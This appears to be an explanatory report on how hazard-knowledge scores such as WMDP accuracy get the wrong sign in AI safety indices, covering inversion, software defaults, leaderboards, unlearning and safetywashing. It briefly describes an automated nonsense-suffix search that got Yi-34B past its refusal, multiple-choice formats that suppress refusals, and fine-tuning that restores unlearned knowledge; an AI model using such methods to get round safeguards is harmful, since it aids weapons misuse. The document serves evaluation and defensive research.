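# Dangerous-knowledge scores in AI safety indices: sign errors and how to avoid them

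## Dangerous-knowledge tests and how safety indices are built

An AI safety index combines the results of several tests into one number for how safe a language model is. Most of these tests produce protective scores, where higher means safer, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests or resists attempts to trick it. A few produce hazard-knowledge scores, which measure how accurately the model answers questions about making weapons or breaking into computers. A model with a higher hazard-knowledge score could be more useful to someone planning mass harm. An index that includes both kinds of score must reverse the hazard-knowledge scores before averaging, or combine the two by some other rule. Averaging without this reversal is a sign error, which makes a model's safety rating rise with its knowledge of dangerous things.

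### What WMDP asks

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public test of hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (An announcement from the Center for AI Safety, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157, the count for an earlier release, so scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable.)

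Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attack would go. The biology part covers past bioweapons programmes, methods for reconstructing viruses and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The cybersecurity part covers the stages of an attack from reconnaissance to control of the compromised machine. Well over half of it concerns finding and weaponising software flaws, which is often the hardest stage. The chemistry part covers the steps from buying the ingredients to deploying the product.

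Li and colleagues test knowledge that is a precursor to, a neighbour of or a component of dangerous knowledge. They don't ask for weapon recipes, because a public answer key would reveal them. Work on enhancing known pathogens, for instance, is a precursor to developing new ones. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and a question can cover any of these components. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more judged whether each biology and chemistry question revealed sensitive information.

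The reviewers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and the team kept them as a private set. One model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, which suggests that public scores track knowledge of the more sensitive material. This evidence covers only one small model and one subject, though the two scores were also similar after the researchers had removed most of the model's hazardous biology knowledge.

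To score a model, Li and colleagues show it a question, the four options and the word "Answer:", with no worked examples. The model assigns a number called a logit to every possible next piece of text. The researchers take whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit as the model's choice. Accuracy, *a*, is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and random guessing gives *a* = 0.25. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on biology, 55.3% on cybersecurity and 64.7% on chemistry. Yi-34B, an open model of the same period, scored 75.3%, 49.7% and 58.6%.

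Yi-34B's overall WMDP score depends on how the three subjects are combined. Averaging the subject scores gives 61.2%, while pooling all 3,668 questions gives 59.6%. The two differ because cybersecurity supplies 54% of the questions.

### Knowing and helping

A refusal test sends a model harmful requests in plain language and counts how often it declines. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a safety test for models that write out their reasoning, checks the answers to 1,128 harmful queries for stock refusal phrases and reports the share that contain none. That share only approximates the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests a model helps with, because an answer can omit those phrases and still not help. For example, 54% of the answers from Qwen3-4B contained no explicit refusal, yet their average harm rating was only 11 on a scale of 0 to 100.

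A hypothetical model called Heron answers 2,751 of the 3,668 WMDP questions correctly, so *a* = 0.75. It refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests, which gives a refusal rate of 0.95 and a compliance rate of 0.05. If someone retrains Heron to be more compliant and it then refuses only 20 of those requests, its refusal rate drops to 0.10. Its WMDP accuracy can stay at 0.75 because the retraining didn't remove its knowledge of virology. WMDP measures what Heron could explain, while the refusal test measures what it will explain when asked directly. The WMDP scoring method also separates the two, because researchers read the answer letter from the logits, so the model has no opportunity to write a refusal.

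Yi-34B behaved much like Heron. It answered three quarters of the biology questions correctly but refused when Li and colleagues asked it outright how to make influenza more virulent. Within 50 steps, an automated search then found a string of nonsense text that got the model to start answering when added to the request.

A low score on WMDP is easier to interpret than a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows in the right order. Neither interpretation depends on whether the model refuses requests.

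### Choosing and orienting the tests

Methods for building composite indices, which combine several scores into a single number by a stated rule, come from work on comparing countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the result. For an index of language models, the five essential steps are choosing the tests, orienting them in the same direction, putting them on a common scale, weighting them and aggregating them.

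The choice of tests depends on what the index is meant to measure. The handbook's example is an innovation index that combines research spending with the number of new products. If the index is meant to measure innovation performance, it should include only the products, because spending is an input. Hazardous knowledge is an input to misuse in roughly the same way, so anyone building a safety index has to decide early whether to rate what a model contains or what it does.

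Orientation is the direction in which a score counts as better within the index. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* instructs developers to adjust directions so that "higher indicator scores correspond to better performance in the concept being measured". *COIN Tool (beta version)* (Saisana, Becker and colleagues, 2017), a spreadsheet that implements many of the handbook's recommendations, also allows the reverse convention, provided that all the indicators run the same way. Users must declare each indicator's direction, entering 1 for good and −1 for bad. Safety indices would benefit from declaring signs too, because outsiders could then check them.

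Under this rule, an indicator's sign depends on the concept being measured. *normalise_ci*, Vidoli's documentation for index-building software, defines an indicator's polarity as the sign of its relationship to the phenomenon, so unemployment is negative in an index of well-being. The software guide *Mazziotta-Pareto Index (MPI) method* likewise has one setting for indices where higher values are better, such as well-being, and another for indices where higher values are worse, such as poverty. WMDP accuracy is positive in an index of risk, because more knowledge means more risk. It is also positive in an index of general capability, but negative in an index of safety.

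In Li and colleagues' results table, lower scores are better on WMDP and higher scores are better on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge that includes a virology section. When the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from Yi-34B, its WMDP biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and its MMLU virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3%. The model lost biology knowledge in both cases, but they count the first drop as success and the second as damage because they use WMDP to measure hazard and MMLU to measure usefulness.

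### Inversion and scaling

The simplest way to invert, or reverse, an accuracy *a* between 0 and 1 is to replace it with 1 − *a*, so Heron's 0.75 becomes 0.25. When the tests in an index use different units or their scores cover different ranges, the index's makers usually rescale the scores at the same time. *Step 4 Normalisation* (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2023), training material from the Joint Research Centre, covers the two most common methods.

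Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value in the group and divides by the range:

I = (x − min) / (max − min)

The worst and best values land on 0 and 1, and the inverted score is 1 − I. Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

For z-scores, the inverted score is −z. Domínguez-Torreiro gives an example using employment and long-term unemployment in 27 countries. Long-term unemployment ranges from 0.5% to 7.7% with a mean of 2.15%, so the mean becomes (2.15 − 0.5) / 7.2 = 0.23 under min-max scaling and 0.77 after inversion. Inversion changes the correlation between long-term unemployment and the employment rate from −0.74 to +0.74.

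The table below applies all three inversions to the WMDP biology accuracies that Li and colleagues report for four models.

| Model | Accuracy *a* | 1 − *a* | Inverted min-max | Inverted z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 0.637 | 0.363 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.748 | 0.252 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Yi-34B | 0.753 | 0.247 | 0.37 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.822 | 0.178 | 0.00 | −1.24 |

The models are in the same order in every column, but the gaps between their scores differ. The gap between Zephyr-7B and GPT-4 is 0.185 under 1 − *a*, but min-max scaling stretches it to 1, which gives the biology test far more influence on the final average. The OECD handbook warns about this effect for indicators whose values lie close together.

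A model's min-max score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding the version of Yi-34B with its hazardous knowledge removed, which has a raw score of 0.307, lowers Zephyr-7B's min-max score from 1.00 to 0.36.

The plain 1 − *a* also has a flaw. A model that knows nothing and guesses scores 0.25 on average, so its inverted score is 0.75, and a model can score higher than that only by answering worse than chance. Replacing the observed minimum and maximum with fixed reference points, which Domínguez-Torreiro calls goalposts, would fix this. With 0.25 as the lower goalpost and 1 as the upper, the inverted score is (1 − *a*) / 0.75. A guesser then gets 1 on average, and Heron gets 0.33.

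### Weights and aggregation

According to the OECD handbook, most composite indices weight every indicator equally, which is still a choice of weights. If the makers average the tests within groups and then average the groups, a test in a small group counts for more than a test in a large one. If two tests measure nearly the same thing, the index counts it twice.

Safety indices usually combine test scores with a weighted average. For Heron, with 1 − *a* = 0.25 and a refusal rate of 0.95, an equal-weight average gives 0.60. This method lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on another, which the handbook calls compensability. Here, Heron's refusals offset its dangerous knowledge. A geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, gives 0.49 because it penalises a low score more heavily. How far good refusals should make up for dangerous knowledge depends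 on how misuse happens, so choosing an average involves an assumption about misuse, even if nobody intended to make one.

### SafeRBench as a worked example

SafeRBench is a small index that has to mix directions. Gao and colleagues take ten measures of how 19 reasoning models respond to harmful queries, scale each to run from 0 to 1, and sort them into two groups. The Risk Exposure Score (RES) is the average of four measures on which lower is safer: the share of harmful material in the reasoning, the share of answers without an explicit refusal, and two grades for how harmful and how practicable the answer is. The Safety Awareness Score (SAS) is the average of six on which higher is safer, among them how much of the reasoning goes to flagging problems and whether the model recognises the user's intent early. The overall score is

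Overall Safety = 0.5 × (1 − RES + SAS)

This is the average of SAS and inverted RES (1 − RES). The 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. Dropping it but keeping the minus sign would lower every model's score by 0.5 without changing their order.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top scorer, has exposure measures of 3.01, 29.52, 3.22 and 17.20 on a scale of 100, which average 13.24. Its awareness measures average 66.06. Its overall score is 0.5 × (100 − 13.24 + 66.06) = 76.41. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model comes last, with an exposure of 65.38, an awareness of 32.87 and an overall score of 33.75. Had Gao and colleagues averaged exposure (RES) and awareness (SAS) without first subtracting exposure from 100, the DeepSeek model would have scored higher than the Qwen model, 49.1 to 39.7.

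In the formula, each exposure measure carries one eighth of the total weight and each awareness measure one twelfth, because the groups differ in size.

The signs of two awareness measures also need checking. Gao and colleagues define Risk Reduction as a distance from the ideal outcome, so lower is better, but they average it with measures where higher is better. Their reported values are highest for some of the safest models, so they have probably reversed the measure already, but anyone recomputing the index from the printed definition would need to do the same. Response Complexity counts longer answers with longer sentences as safer. Across the 19 models, those with higher complexity scores do tend to give less harmful answers (a rank correlation of about −0.53). But in the sample transcripts, an answer from Qwen3-235B-A22B on how an email virus steals bank details scores 190.9 for complexity,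 about twice as much as a refusal from Qwen3-32B. The correlation across models is therefore weak evidence that individual answers should be scored this way.

SafeRBench has no hazard-knowledge score, since all ten measures come from what a model writes in response to requests. If WMDP accuracy (*a*) were added to the exposure measures, it should be entered as *a*, because the formula already inverts that group. Entering 1 − *a* would invert it twice and count knowledge as safety. In the awareness group, it should be entered as 1 − *a*. A 10-percentage-point increase in WMDP accuracy would then lower the overall score by 1 point if the measure were in the exposure group, or by about 0.7 points if it were in the awareness group.

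## How a dangerous-knowledge score comes to be counted as a merit

People who build safety indices rarely run every test themselves. They take scores from evaluation software, test catalogues, leaderboards and other developers' reports, most of which present WMDP accuracy like any other exam result, where higher is better. That suits a measure of what models know, but in a safety average a higher WMDP score should count against the model. An index that uses the scores unchanged can therefore reward dangerous knowledge without anyone having decided that it should.

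### Software that treats accuracy as better when higher

Many researchers run their tests with lm-evaluation-harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI that puts questions to a model and scores the answers. Its guide *Scoring & Metrics* describes a true-or-false field, higher_is_better, that records "whether higher values indicate better performance". Someone adding a test can set this field in the test's configuration file. If they leave it out, the harness uses the metric's default.

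The source code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics* has a field that records whether a higher score is better. The code sets the default to true once for the accuracy metric, acc, and to false for metrics such as the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The field therefore separates measures of success from measures of error. The default doesn't depend on the subject of the questions, so it is the same for a question about enhancing a virus as for one about French history.

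A WMDP task could end up with higher_is_better set to true in two ways. If the task file's author specifies no metrics, the harness scores a multiple-choice test by accuracy and treats higher as better. The author might also adapt the file of a similar test, such as MMLU, which has the same four-option format. The MMLU template sets higher_is_better to true, according to a copy of the harness's files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Anyone who relies on the field for WMDP should check the task file for an explicit false, because without one the harness treats higher WMDP accuracy as better.

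The field doesn't change the accuracy, but it causes an error if an index maker's code keeps a score when the field is true and inverts it when the field is false. Heron, the hypothetical model with a WMDP accuracy of 0.75 and a refusal rate of 0.95, would then average 0.85 instead of 0.60. If further training raised its WMDP accuracy to 0.85, the faulty index would rise to 0.90, while the correct one would fall to 0.55.

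Changing the field to false would fix this index but break a capability index that used the same code, because one field in a task file can't mark a higher score as better for one index and worse for the other.

### A safety category scored by accuracy

Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists *WMDP* under "Safeguards". The test's page describes the scoring as simple accuracy, with no note on whether a higher or lower score is safer.

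The "Safeguards" category makes some sense, because the page describes WMDP as both a measure of hazardous knowledge and a benchmark for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Unlearning is a safeguard, and WMDP shows whether it worked. But successful unlearning lowers accuracy on WMDP, while the word "Safeguards" suggests that higher scores are better.

A developer who averaged every score in a category like this would make a sign error. Inspect Evals could make the error larger because it splits WMDP into separate biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tasks. If the developer averaged those three with three refusal tests, dangerous knowledge would make up half the safety score. The WMDP page contains no such average, but the category makes the error easy to make.

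A short note on whether a high score is good or bad would help. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a study of how to test models with fewer questions, includes WMDP biology among its six safety benchmarks and notes in brackets that a correct answer counts as unsafe behaviour. Readers therefore know how to interpret about 36,900 answers from 29 models before combining them with other results.

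### Leaderboards that put the highest score first

In June 2026, the *WMDP* page on LLM Stats, a website that compares language models, showed xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking as the leader with a score of 0.840. No other model was listed. The page tagged the test with biology, chemistry, healthcare and safety, and described it as a measure of a model's capacity to help malicious actors make or use weapons of mass destruction.

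With only one model listed, the ranking can't be wrong. If more were added, the same layout would rank the model that knew the most about weapons first, and someone who selected tests by the "safety" tag could easily read that as a good safety result.

Three rankings on Wizwand, a website that ranks published methods by their test results, are in the wrong order. They compare unlearning methods, which aim to lower a model's WMDP accuracy towards the guessing rate of 25%, but they place the original model, with no unlearning applied, above every method. *Knowledge Unlearning on WMDP bio* puts "Base" first at 71.2%, while methods that reach about 25% appear far down the list. *Machine Unlearning on WMDP Bio (test)* puts "Base model" first at 63.7%, and *Knowledge Unlearning on WMDP (Bio and Cyber Domains)* puts "before unlearning" first at 75.9%.

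Sorting from low to high would be better but not enough, because a method that completely ruined the model would also score about 25%. A ranking of unlearning methods therefore needs a general test such as MMLU as well as WMDP.

Developers' risk reports can also make high scores look like merits. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes the model's WMDP scores of 0.84 on biology and 0.66 on chemistry as part of an "accuracy advantage", and calls the increases of 2 and 3 percentage points over an earlier model, Nova Pro, "gains". The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on the programming model CWM, prints the highest WMDP scores in bold, as tables often do for the best result. Those scores, 86.4% on biology and 76.5% on chemistry, both belong to Llama 4 Maverick. CWM scored lowest, with 78.1% and 64.6%, which is the more reassuring result in a report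 about risk.

Neither report combines these scores into a safety average. Readers can probably tell from the context whether a higher score is good or bad for safety, but a program that copies the bold numbers into a database can't.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more careful. GLM-5.3 scored highest on WMDP chemistry, at 78.2%, and Beam scored 62.4%. The report explains that higher accuracy indicates more of the tested knowledge "rather than stronger safety safeguards".

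### Inverting a score twice

An index maker who knows that WMDP accuracy needs inverting can still get the sign wrong if the source has already inverted it. The second inversion cancels the first, because 1 − (1 − *a*) = *a*.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, makes it easy to count dangerous knowledge as a merit by mistake. An appendix explains that higher safety scores are better and that the WMDP figure is an error rate, the share of questions the model got wrong. But the results tables label the row only "WMDP". Someone who copies the row without reading the appendix may mistake the numbers for accuracies and subtract them from 100.

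The table below shows the effect on five of the models in the report. A rank of 1 means safest.

| Model | Printed WMDP value | Rank as printed | Value after second inversion | Rank after second inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 35.6 | 1 | 64.4 | 5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 32.7 | 2 | 67.3 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 31.0 | 3 | 69.0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30.9 | 4 | 69.1 | 2 |
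| Qwen 3 32B | 24.0 | 5 | 76.0 | 1 |

Qwen 3 32B answered 76% of the questions correctly, more than any other model in the table, but the second inversion makes it look the safest. A reader might suspect the inversion from the printed value of 24.0%, since an accuracy that low would be slightly worse than guessing.

The mistake is harder to see once WMDP is part of an average. On HarmBench, a test of how models respond to harmful requests, K2-V2 scored 99.7 and Qwen 3 32B scored 67.3. Averaging HarmBench with the printed WMDP values puts K2-V2 ahead by 22.0 points. Inverting the WMDP values a second time reduces that lead to 10.4 points but leaves K2-V2 ahead, so a reader can't detect the mistake from the order of these two models.

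The appendix describes all the reported metrics as better when higher, but the same tables include measures of social bias on which values closer to zero are better. An index maker who applied the general rule to every row would also reward bias.

The Code World Model (CWM) report gives WMDP accuracies, while Olmo 3 gives error rates. If an index maker puts both in one "WMDP" column, leaving the column as it is gives CWM's scores the wrong sign, and inverting the whole column gives Olmo 3's scores the wrong sign.

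*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, documents a mismatch of this kind between two tests. Both ask models to predict the severity rating of a software flaw. CTI-Bench reports the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average distance between the model's ratings and the correct ones, so lower is better. AthenaBench converts the same quantity into a score where higher is better:

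Score = 100 × max(0, 1 − MAD / 7.7)

A model whose ratings are off by 0.77 on average gets 0.77 on CTI-Bench and 90 on AthenaBench. A model off by 1.54 gets 1.54 and 80. Sorting the scores from high to low therefore puts the less accurate model first on CTI-Bench but second on AthenaBench. The audit shows that the two conventions conflict, but not that anyone published a wrong ranking because of it.

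### One name for several quantities

"WMDP" can also refer to different measurements. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, note that a WMDP "safety score" is usually either accuracy or its complement, depending on who is using it. Their own experiment also measures the share of WMDP questions that a model refuses to answer. A higher refusal rate is safer, so this score shouldn't be inverted.

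To measure refusals, the researchers removed the answer options and reworded questions where necessary, so that a model had to reply in its own words. They put each question to Llama-3.1-8B ten times and to Qwen3-8B eight times, then searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't". Llama refused a substantial share of the questions, and Qwen refused far fewer. When the researchers restored the options and asked for a letter, refusals almost disappeared, even on questions Llama had refused in most of the open-ended runs.

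The models were about as accurate on the questions they had refused as on those they had always answered. The correlation between accuracy and refusals wasn't statistically significant, so an index maker can't use one to estimate the other. Both models are small, and a search for stock phrases will miss some refusals, but the result is consistent with the distinction between what a model knows and what it will help with.

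Epifantsev and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter rises sharply in the middle layers, while the signal for a refusal stays flat. They then switched off the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that contributed most to the choice of letter. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. The effect was modest, and weaker in Qwen, but it suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. A high multiple-choice score is therefore poor evidence that a model's safeguards have failed.

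When models write out their answers, refusals can affect accuracy directly. Olmo 3's scoring accepts only a correctly formatted, unambiguous final answer, so refusals and garbled replies both count as wrong. After inversion, both look like missing knowledge and make the model appear safer. The distortion is sometimes small. In the Code World Model report, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other models refused none.

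The treatment of unusable outputs can also greatly change a model's safety score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* describes a test in which Gemma-4 had to classify software flaws. The scoring program found a usable answer in only 2 of its 1,000 outputs, and both were correct. The model's accuracy was therefore 0.2% of all outputs, or 100% of the usable ones. If this happened on WMDP, inversion would give the model a safety score of 99.8% if the index maker counted unusable outputs as wrong, or 0% if it excluded them.

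Some researchers deliberately use WMDP accuracy to measure behaviour. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) presents SciGuard, which adds safety controls around a language model such as GPT-4. In a test with a risk-averse instruction before each question, SciGuard scored significantly lower than GPT-4 on WMDP chemistry, and the paper treats this as stronger resistance to misuse. SciGuard doesn't remove anything from GPT-4, and it scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on a sample of 200 MMLU questions (85.5% to 83.5%), so the lower chemistry score probably reflects answers that SciGuard withheld.

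A lower score still means a safer system in this example, so the sign is right. But an index that treated the score as a measure of knowledge would rate SciGuard as if the chemistry knowledge had been removed from GPT-4. If the index also included a refusal test, it would credit SciGuard twice for refusing.

### An index that should count dangerous knowledge upward

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, publishes a dashboard of AI models' scores on biology tests. It covers more than three years of models from nine companies and includes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions on practical laboratory virology. SecureBio combines scores into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. A model that knows more virology should score higher on this index, because the index measures what models can do in biology.

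SecureBio measures and reports safeguards as well as capabilities, so a reader can see that a model has become better at virology and separately look at how well its developer has safeguarded that ability. A high Bio Capabilities Index may well be a reason for concern, but the name makes clear that a higher number means greater capability.

Inspect Evals and SecureBio both give a higher score for more correct answers, but Inspect Evals puts the result in a category called "Safeguards", while SecureBio puts it in an index of capabilities. SecureBio's index could still cause a sign error if someone added it to a safety average without reversing it, and the error would affect the results of several biology tests at once.

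### Documented errors

Nobody appears to have documented a published safety average that added raw hazard-knowledge scores. Inspect Evals, LLM Stats and Olmo 3 present WMDP in ways that could lead to this error, but Olmo 3 orients its own scores correctly, and the WMDP pages of the other two don't compute a safety average. Wizwand's rankings do run in the wrong direction, but they rank methods by WMDP results and aren't safety indices.

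The closest example involving an average comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which combines three tests of refusal. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses readily tends to do well on the harmful requests and badly on the harmless ones. When the paper averaged the three tests without reversing any of them, their mean correlation was −0.18, so they partly cancelled each other out. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard made the three tests point the same way, and also improved a larger composite of eight benchmarks.

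This shows that scoring one test in the wrong direction can distort an average, but the researchers built the faulty average for comparison, and it includes no test of hazardous knowledge. The correct direction also depends on what the average is meant to measure. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests, which makes sense if the average measures only strictness, but not if it also measures usefulness.

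The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the error is rare. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports four scoring errors in two leaderboards for AI agents. The researchers found them in a few days from public records, without running any models. The faulty scores looked normal and triggered no error messages, and the researchers found each mistake only by recomputing the score from more detailed data. They expect undiscovered errors to outnumber the known ones, because people rarely recompute leaderboards.

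Their examples include how a program adds up usage and when it calculates a reward, so they can't show how often safety indices get a sign wrong. But a raw WMDP accuracy would be just as hard to spot, since it lies between 0 and 1 like its inverted version. The error's frequency is unknown, and estimating it would require recomputing many published safety averages from their component scores.

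## The case for inverting the score and averaging it

The simplest way to correct a sign error is to invert WMDP accuracy and average the result with the protective scores. People who favour this method argue that dangerous knowledge is a hazard even in a model that refuses every harmful request, so an index should reward developers for removing it.

### Why missing knowledge counts as safety

Developers mainly prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, but Li and colleagues point out that attackers can defeat this training with prompts called jailbreaks. Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the training data, but anyone able to train the model further can put it back. Li and colleagues therefore propose making the model unlearn hazardous knowledge as the last step before a company offers it to customers. An attacker who jailbroke the model would then gain little,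 because it would have nothing useful to disclose.

Knowledge can increase the risk from bioweapons even if a lack of equipment, ingredients or laboratory skill is what holds attackers back. Li and colleagues argue that automation and outsourced laboratory work may remove those obstacles. Some knowledge also helps an attacker get past them directly, such as knowing the gaps in how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. And knowledge of a deadlier pathogen raises the expected damage even if most attempts still fail.

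Averaging the inverted score into the index gives developers an incentive to remove dangerous knowledge. The hypothetical Heron has an equal-weight index of 0.60 after inversion. If its developer used unlearning to cut its WMDP accuracy from 0.75 to 0.30, the index would rise to 0.825. Raising its refusal rate from 0.95 to 1 would add only 0.025. Without the inversion, the same unlearning would lower Heron's index from 0.85 to 0.625, penalizing the developer for making the model safer.

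### One model before and after unlearning

Inversion works best when it compares two versions of the same model. Li and colleagues made such pairs with a method they call Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It changes a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, by further training on two sets of text. The "forget" set contains biology papers and passages about hacking, and the "retain" set contains ordinary Wikipedia text. Training minimises a combined loss:

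L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² over the hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² over the ordinary text

Here M_updated(t) and M_frozen(t) are the activations of the changed and original models on text *t*. The vector *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* sets how far activations are pushed along it, and α sets the balance between the forget and retain terms. The forget term drives activations on hazardous text towards large, meaningless values that later layers process poorly. The retain term keeps activations on ordinary text close to the original.

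The researchers didn't train on the WMDP questions, so the models couldn't just learn to fail the test. But the biology forget set included the papers the questions were based on, so it probably matched the test closely.

The table shows the results as percentages, except for MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality that GPT-4 grades.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
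|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, after RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, after RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

Inverted biology scores rise by 32 to 45 points while MMLU falls by no more than 2, so general weakness can't explain the improvement. Chemistry scores fall by only 3.2 points in Yi-34B and by less in the other models. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure that removing it was worth the loss of general ability.

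Accuracy fell more in neighbouring subjects than across MMLU as a whole. Yi-34B's accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 84% to 46%, though its accuracy on college biology fell only from 88.9% to 84.0%. Defenders need computer security knowledge too, so Li and colleagues suggest giving approved professionals the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. An index would have to rate the two versions separately.

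### Whether attackers can recover the knowledge

A low WMDP score is reassuring only if the model has lost the knowledge, which might still be present without affecting its answers. Li and colleagues checked for this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer.

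The researchers also attacked Yi-34B with the automated search that had broken the original model within 50 steps. After 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours on one processor, the unlearned version still produced gibberish. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since they tried one kind of attack on one request from each subject.

However, Mistral-7B's WMDP cybersecurity score recovered when Li and colleagues trained the unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set. That text contains hazardous material, so we can't tell from this experiment how much knowledge the model recovered and how much it learned anew, though the difference wouldn't matter to an attacker. Li and colleagues suggest that RMU, which alters only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it erases it.

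The claim that no trick can extract missing knowledge is therefore more reliable for a model behind a company's interface than for one whose weights anyone can download. A company can repeat the unlearning after a customer trains its model, but not on a downloaded copy. The same inverted WMDP score should therefore give less confidence in an open model than in a closed one.

### How WMDP scores track general ability

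*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) adds an argument about incentives to the earlier reason for inverting WMDP. It defines safetywashing as presenting improvements in general ability as improvements in safety. If a safety test mostly measures ability, a developer can raise its score by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress. Nine of the paper's twelve researchers had also worked on WMDP, so this isn't an outside assessment of the test.

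To find out which tests carry this risk, Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capabilities score. They collected results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and put them in a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, called the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's score is its row multiplied by those weights:

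Capabilities score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This works like a weighted average that gives more weight to the tests that best separate strong models from weak ones. Among the 26 chat models, PC₁ accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results. Scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, PC₁ accounted for 78.3%.

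Next they converted every safety score so that higher meant safer. For example, they replaced the share of successful attacks with the share of failed attacks, and WMDP accuracy with its inverse. A test's capabilities correlation is the rank correlation between its converted safety scores and the models' capabilities scores. A correlation of +100% means that ranking the models by safety gives the same order as ranking them by capabilities, and −100% means the order is exactly reversed.

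| Test, oriented so that higher is safer | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| HarmBench, direct biochemical requests | −9.3% | −58.0% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| Sycophancy (not just agreeing with the user) | −66.8% | −65.6% |
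| WMDP chemistry | −81.1% | −90.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | −86.0% | −88.4% |
| WMDP biology | −87.5% | −92.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study rose strongly with ability. A developer could raise its QuALITY or TruthfulQA score just by scaling up, but the same scaling would normally lower an inverted WMDP score. The inverted score's correlations with training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, were similar, at −91.1% for biology, −83.0% for chemistry and −85.7% for cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP isn't prone to safetywashing, because a high inverted score reflects suppression of specific harmful abilities.

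Inverting WMDP also corrects an average that would otherwise overstate the safety of strong models. An index made of tests like ETHICS and TruthfulQA would rise with nearly every new generation of models. Ren and colleagues reject the idea that greater ability improves every kind of safety, because a model that makes fewer mistakes can also be more useful to someone planning an attack. With an inverted hazard-knowledge score, the total reflects that risk.

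The correlations don't prove that inversion is right, though. Without inversion, the same data would have given a correlation of +87.5% for biology. The study shows how closely hazardous knowledge follows ability, which can also help expose a wrong sign, but the case for counting that knowledge against a model depends on the argument about misuse.

Chat training seems to change what models will help with far more than what they know, which also supports treating knowledge separately from behaviour. On direct biochemical requests, the correlation is −58.0% among base models but only −9.3% among chat models, presumably because developers have trained many chat models to refuse. The WMDP biology correlation is nearly the same in both groups.

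### Would the correlations hold for newer models?

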